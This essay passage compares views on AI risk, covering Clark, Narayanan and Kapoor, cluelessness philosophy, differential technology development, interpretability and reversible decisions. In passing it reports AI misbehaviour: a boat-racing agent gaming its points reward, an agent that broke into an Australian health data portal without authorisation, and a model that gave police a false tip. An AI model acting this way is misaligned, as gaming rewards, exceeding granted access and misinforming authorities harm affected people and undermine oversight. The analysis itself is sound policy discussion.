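Jack Clark, another Anthropic founder, described more mixed feelings that October at a conference in Berkeley. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) said he expected AI to go further than almost anyone thinks and believed that developers could align it. But he was also "deeply afraid", because companies are growing very powerful systems that they don't fully understand. He compared people to a child who turns on the bedroom light to check a frightening shape, except that the child finds a pile of clothes on a chair and people looking at AI find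 a real creature.

Clark's main advice was that AI companies should spend less time explaining the dangers that most concern them and more time listening to labour groups, religious leaders and others. He also wanted the public to force companies, including his own, to publish what they know about AI's effects on jobs and mental health and about misaligned systems. He expects a crisis sooner or later, which would let politicians do things they can't do now, and he wants the information to be available by then. Steering in this way doesn't require anyone to predict what the crisis will be.

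In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think of AI as a tool like electricity or the internet, not as a creature. Such tools can transform society, but this takes decades because companies have to turn new methods into products, and then people have to change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity until nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories around it.

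Clark disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about what to conclude from a toy example. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of finishing the race, the program drove the boat in circles through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, because that scored more. Clark sees no real difference between this program and a language model trained to be helpful, since both optimise an imperfect measure of what people want. Narayanan and Kapoor think an agent built this way would be more useless than dangerous in the real world, and that organisations would try it on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones.

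The incidents of 2026 fit Clark's view better. An OpenAI agent broke into the Australian health data portal without anyone having decided to trust it with the data, so trying it on minor tasks first was no protection. But the two computer scientists can reasonably answer that a more secure portal would have kept the agent out, whatever it was trying to do.

Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident than Clark that people can control individual AI systems, but they doubt that governments can control who has them, because the knowledge is widespread and costs keep falling. Their main policy is therefore *resilience*, the ability to limit harm and recover from it, rather than *nonproliferation*, which means limiting the number of people who can get powerful AI. Against fraudulent emails, for example, they recommend better spam filters and browser warnings instead of limits on what AI can write.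 A ban on spreading powerful models may fail completely if someone leaks one, whereas a society with many separate defences can lose one and keep the rest.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) points out that programs have found software flaws faster than any human for years, and that anyone can download them. Defenders learned to use these programs well, partly because they have better access to their own systems than attackers do. Still, in the internet's rough early years, 15-year-olds brought down major shopping sites.

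Resilience needs a government that can pass laws, fund defences, coordinate its agencies and warn schools and hospitals in time. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US federal government isn't known for being good at this. Resilience also takes time to build. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If it spreads quickly, a small hospital may face new attacks long before it has new defences. Finally, resilience only works if people can recover from the harm. Some of the measures Kapoor and Narayanan favour, such as releasing open models, could make a superintelligence harder to control. They acknowledge this and want governments to be ready to change course.

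### Five actors and ten points

Suppose that the chance of a good outcome from superintelligence is 60%, and that five independent actors, such as two companies, two governments and a campaign group, can each raise or lower it by 2 percentage points. If their effects add up, the chance is 70% when all five help and 50% when all five do harm. Together they make a difference of 20 percentage points, though none of them controls the result.

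Even one actor's share of influence is worth having. If a bad outcome would kill all eight billion people alive, raising the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points would save 160 million lives on average.

If all five actors mean well but one is mistaken about the direction of its effect, the chance is 66% instead of 70%. That actor takes away 2 points instead of adding 2.

| Actors mistaken about their direction | Chance of a good outcome |
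|---|---|
| None | 70% |
| One | 66% |
| Two | 62% |
| Three | 58% |
| Four | 54% |
| Five | 50% |

If three are mistaken, the world would have been better off if all five had done nothing.

If each actor has probability q of pushing in the right direction, their average combined effect is 5 × 2 × (2q − 1) points. If they are right 60% of the time, that is 2 points. Doubling their power would raise it to 4, but making them right 80% of the time would raise it to 6. A company that isn't sure whether it is helping may do more good by finding out than by becoming more powerful.

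As with safeguards, it also matters whether the actors fail together. If each of five actors has a 20% chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them are wrong is about 0.03% when they judge independently, but 20% when they all rely on the same theory.

### Not knowing which way you push

*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen, 2019) retells a priest's story about Johann Kühberger, who said he had once saved a boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

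The philosopher James Lenman used the unpredictability of such effects in 2000 to attack consequentialism, the theory that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman* (2009) lays out his argument. Any action that affects who is born has enormous effects that nobody can trace, and many ordinary actions affect who is born. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. So if only actual consequences count, we can hardly ever tell whether an act is right, and we couldn't even tell whether Hitler was wrong to start the Holocaust. We plainly can tell that he was wrong, so Lenman concluded that the theory is false.

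Philosophers now call this problem *cluelessness*. It doesn't affect only consequentialists, because nearly everyone thinks consequences matter to some extent.

Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), rejects two reasons for ignoring an action's unforeseeable effects. The first is that effects fade with time. But if you help an old woman across the road, you delay other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive different children as a result. Those children will affect others for as long as there are people. The second is that the good and bad effects cancel, but random effects cancel only partly. If an action has 10,000 later effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad, the net effect, good or bad, will on average be about 80 times the size of a single one.

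Greaves nevertheless thinks you should help the old woman. Helping her could conceivably lead to a dictator in the 22nd century, but so could not helping her, and beforehand you have no reason to think either more likely. You should therefore decide based on the good you can foresee.

This reasoning relies on a principle of indifference, which treats possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another. The principle contradicts itself when applied carelessly. If you know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be one half when you divide the possibilities into "red" and "not red", but much less when you list every colour. Greaves accepts that nobody has worked out exactly when the principle is safe to use, but thinks it is clearly safe in the old woman's case.

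She finds a different kind of case more troubling, which she calls complex cluelessness. It has three features:

1. There are reasons to think that one option will have much better indirect effects.
2. There are also reasons to think that the other option will.
3. Nobody knows how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is giving money for mosquito nets, which save children from malaria. Saving them also affects population size, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so nobody can assume that they cancel out.

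*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves believes. This dispute hardly matters for AI, because the big decisions about AI are complex cases with conflicting arguments.

### Did careful companies speed up the race?

OpenAI's founders worried in 2015 that Google would build powerful AI first and keep it to itself, and Anthropic's founders later wanted to be more careful than OpenAI. Critics think both companies mainly made AI arrive sooner.

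The critics have a strong case. OpenAI showed that much larger language models work much better, and in November 2022 it released ChatGPT. Google hurried to announce a rival within about ten weeks. Drago reports that most people at OpenAI had not expected ChatGPT to succeed, and thinks choices like releasing it brought general intelligence decades closer. Anthropic had an early version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. It released Claude the following March, and by 2026 it was leading the race.

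Safety research also contributed. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI on people's judgements of its behaviour, as a step towards alignment. The method later made ChatGPT pleasant to use, which helped attract millions of customers and a lot of investment.

Even Yudkowsky's warnings may have had this effect. In 2023 Sam Altman wrote that, in his opinion, Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had interested people in it, helped DeepMind get funding and influenced the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably exaggerating, but DeepMind's founders did meet one of their first big investors through the Singularity Summit. Telling ambitious people that the first superintelligence will decide everything may make some of them want to build it.

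On the other hand, Google already had chatbots that it hadn't released, and the computing power for large models was becoming available anyway. OpenAI and Anthropic may have brought the technology forward by only a year or two. They also publish embarrassing findings about their own models and let outsiders evaluate them. Whether this was worthwhile depends on how much sooner AI arrived and how much safer it is because of these companies, and nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

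Suppose someone thinking of founding a careful AI company can say only that the chance it would help is between 40% and 70%. If the company could raise or lower the chance of a good outcome by 2 percentage points, its average effect would be between −0.4 and +0.8 points. Mogensen examines a rule for such cases called maximality, which permits any option unless another is better on *every* probability you consider reasonable. Under this rule, the founder may start the company or not, because neither choice is better across the whole range.

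That answer is honest but not very helpful. Greaves observes that people are in the same position when they decide whether to go to war, raise taxes, have children or take a job, and that most of them use their judgement without becoming paralysed. Philosophers who are less worried about cluelessness add that a foreseeable benefit, such as saving a life, is no smaller just because there may be larger effects nobody can see.

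This reply works well for someone who repairs hospital software, but less well for the founder of an AI company, because speeding up a race is a fairly foreseeable effect of starting such a company. People disagree about how large that effect is.

A founder can still prefer projects that would do some good even if the theory behind them is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor call such policies "no regret". Examples include legal protection for whistleblowers, early-warning systems and a duty to report accidents. None is guaranteed to help, but they are much less likely than a new frontier lab to make things worse.

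### Protection first

Early support for solar and wind power was an example of differential technological development, a strategy that Bostrom named in 2002. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022, recommending that governments and funders delay technologies that increase risk and speed up those that reduce it. Technologies can reduce risk by making a dangerous technology safer, defending against it or providing a safer substitute.

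Suppose a technology for making new viruses arrives in ten years and a good defence arrives in twelve. If each year between the two carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, the risk over both years is 1 − 0.95², or about 10%. Bringing the defence forward by two years removes this risk, and so does delaying the dangerous technology by two years. Both technologies still arrive, so changing their timing is compatible with a good deal of determinism.

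*How to be a wise optimist about science and technology* (Nielsen, 2024) gives the example of long-range nuclear missiles, which are less of a threat if an effective shield exists before many countries have them. But Nielsen, a physicist who worked on AI for several years, came to doubt whether he should be doing technical work, and thought about taking his book on neural networks offline. One reason is that useful and harmful techniques are hard to separate. Devices that connect brains to computers might help people resist a rogue superintelligence, for example, but they would also create new ways to harm people.

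Nielsen also considers dangers that no defence could stop, whatever order technologies are developed in. If there were a cheap recipe for making a large black hole on Earth, the only protection would be not to develop the science that leads to it. He doesn't think this example is plausible, and worries more about tiny machines that copy themselves.

The protective technology Amodei had most in mind in 2025 was interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. He wanted researchers to be able to scan a model for dishonesty or a tendency to seek power, much as doctors scan patients with an MRI machine. In one Anthropic experiment, a team gave a model a fault and asked other teams to find it. Several succeeded, some using interpretability tools. Researchers had also identified more than 30 million concepts inside a medium-sized model, although Amodei thought even a small model might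 contain a billion or more.

He described this as a race. He would bet strongly on reliable scans by 2030 to 2035, but thought that AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive in 2026 or 2027. He hoped that restricting chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, some of which they could spend on interpretability. If such AI arrived in 2027, a two-year lead would last only until 2029. Anthropic's own target was more ambitious, to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. Even if reliable scans came too late, a partly working scanner would be useful.

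This strategy only works if people recognise the danger early, which is the half of Collingridge's dilemma that nobody has solved. Drago adds that the strategy takes concentrated effort, a lot of money and a culture that believes it can succeed. The protective technology must also reduce the danger more than it increases it. Training on human judgements was meant to be protective but may have helped start a commercial race, so good intentions are not enough to count a technology as safe.

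### Steps that people can take back

Someone who isn't sure whether their influence will help or harm has a good reason to prefer steps they can reverse. Suppose a company can permanently release a system that has a 70% chance of producing benefits worth 10 and a 30% chance of causing harm worth 20. The average result is 7 − 6 = 1, so the release seems worthwhile. Now suppose a year of testing would show which result to expect, but the delay would subtract 2 from the value. The company would release the system only if the tests showed it would be beneficial, and the average result would be 7 − 2 = 5.

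Economists call the difference option value, because it comes from keeping a choice open. But reversible steps work only when people learn something, can act on it and aren't racing someone who won't wait. If the year of testing teaches the company nothing, it will have paid 2 for a release worth 1. It will also have waited for nothing if a rival releases an equally dangerous system in the meantime, or if its managers have promised investors so much that they will ignore bad results.

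A step that one party can reverse may also be permanent for another. A company can withdraw a model in an hour, but a hospital that dismissed half its clerks after buying the model can't get them all back that week. Judging reversibility fairly therefore means asking how long it would take everyone affected to return to where they were, and who would pay for it.

Avoiding lock-in is harder, because some lock-ins happen without anyone choosing them. Drago describes one that automation could cause. As long as most people earn wages, companies can make money by selling AI that helps workers do their jobs. Once enough people have lost their jobs, that market shrinks, and companies may abandon such tools because replacing workers is more profitable. The job losses could be irreversible as a whole even though each one could be reversed on its own.

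People also can't keep every option open. A treaty that any country could leave overnight would offer little reassurance, and a right offers little protection if the next government can abolish it. Democracies usually deal with this by making their constitutions difficult but not impossible to change. A limit on AI could work similarly. For example, it could expire after five years unless legislatures renew it, so that a mistaken limit wouldn't last forever and a good one wouldn't depend on a company's willingness to keep it.

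Both strategies suit actors with limited influence, because a funder can pay for a defence and a company can delay a release without anyone else's permission. But they are less suited to some dangers. The first release of a superintelligence might be impossible to undo, and careful people would then have to decide whether to release it at all.

### Three conclusions from the same doubt

People who agree that nobody can control a superintelligence draw very different conclusions about whether to build one, partly because doubt about control doesn't settle how likely a good outcome is to begin with. In the example of the five actors, if that chance starts at 5% instead of 60%, the five can raise it to 15% at best, so it makes more sense not to build a superintelligence. If it starts at 60% and somebody will build one anyway, they have good reason to build carefully and try to gain every point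 they can. At 99%, they can add very little.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence. Besides doubting that people could control one, they need the much more confident premise that it would almost certainly kill everyone if uncontrolled. They also need a worldwide halt to be achievable, and a halt is itself an ambitious form of control. They can reply that governments have long experience of controlling factories, materials and people, but none of controlling anything smarter than themselves. That is a reasonable distinction, but it makes their plan depend on politics at least as much as on computer science.

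Amodei and Clark conclude that developers should build superhuman AI and correct course along the way. This works only if serious mistakes show up while they are still small enough to repair and the companies act on them. Events in 2026 only partly support this premise. OpenAI shelved a model that failed its tests, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report that a model had given the police a false tip. The conclusion also depends on Amodei's claim that progress is inexorable. If everyone could stop, a careful company could no longer justify building something dangerous by saying that a careless one would do it instead.

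Narayanan and Kapoor also want to correct course, but for a different reason. They think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent and the real dangers come from people using AI for their own ends. Their approach depends on AI continuing to spread slowly enough for ordinary institutions to adapt.

Aaron Saenz, a writer for the technology website Singularity Hub, concluded that people should accept what comes. "We cannot control intelligence", he wrote, in a passage that The New Atlantis quotes. He was still optimistic, because humanity had done many horrible things and hadn't wiped itself out yet. If machine intelligence proved to be a new Armageddon, he thought people would be wise enough to walk away. If it was benevolent, they would learn to live with its unpredictability, and if it was all-consuming, they would find a way to become part of it.

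Saenz's argument assumes that things will turn out tolerably whatever people do. The New Atlantis compared this to whistling in the dark with your eyes closed while pretending there is plenty of light. Saenz said he never bet against intelligence, but people also use intelligence to do horrible things, and AI could help them do so more effectively. Saenz himself had pointed out that armies were already building robots designed to kill.

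Humanity's survival so far is weak evidence too, because if we had died out, nobody would be here to report it. Turning back from catastrophe would require people to notice the danger in time and still have the power to stop, and Yudkowsky and Soares think people would have lost that power by then. Someone with no influence over AI might reasonably accept whatever happens, but a company or government that can change the odds doesn't have that excuse.
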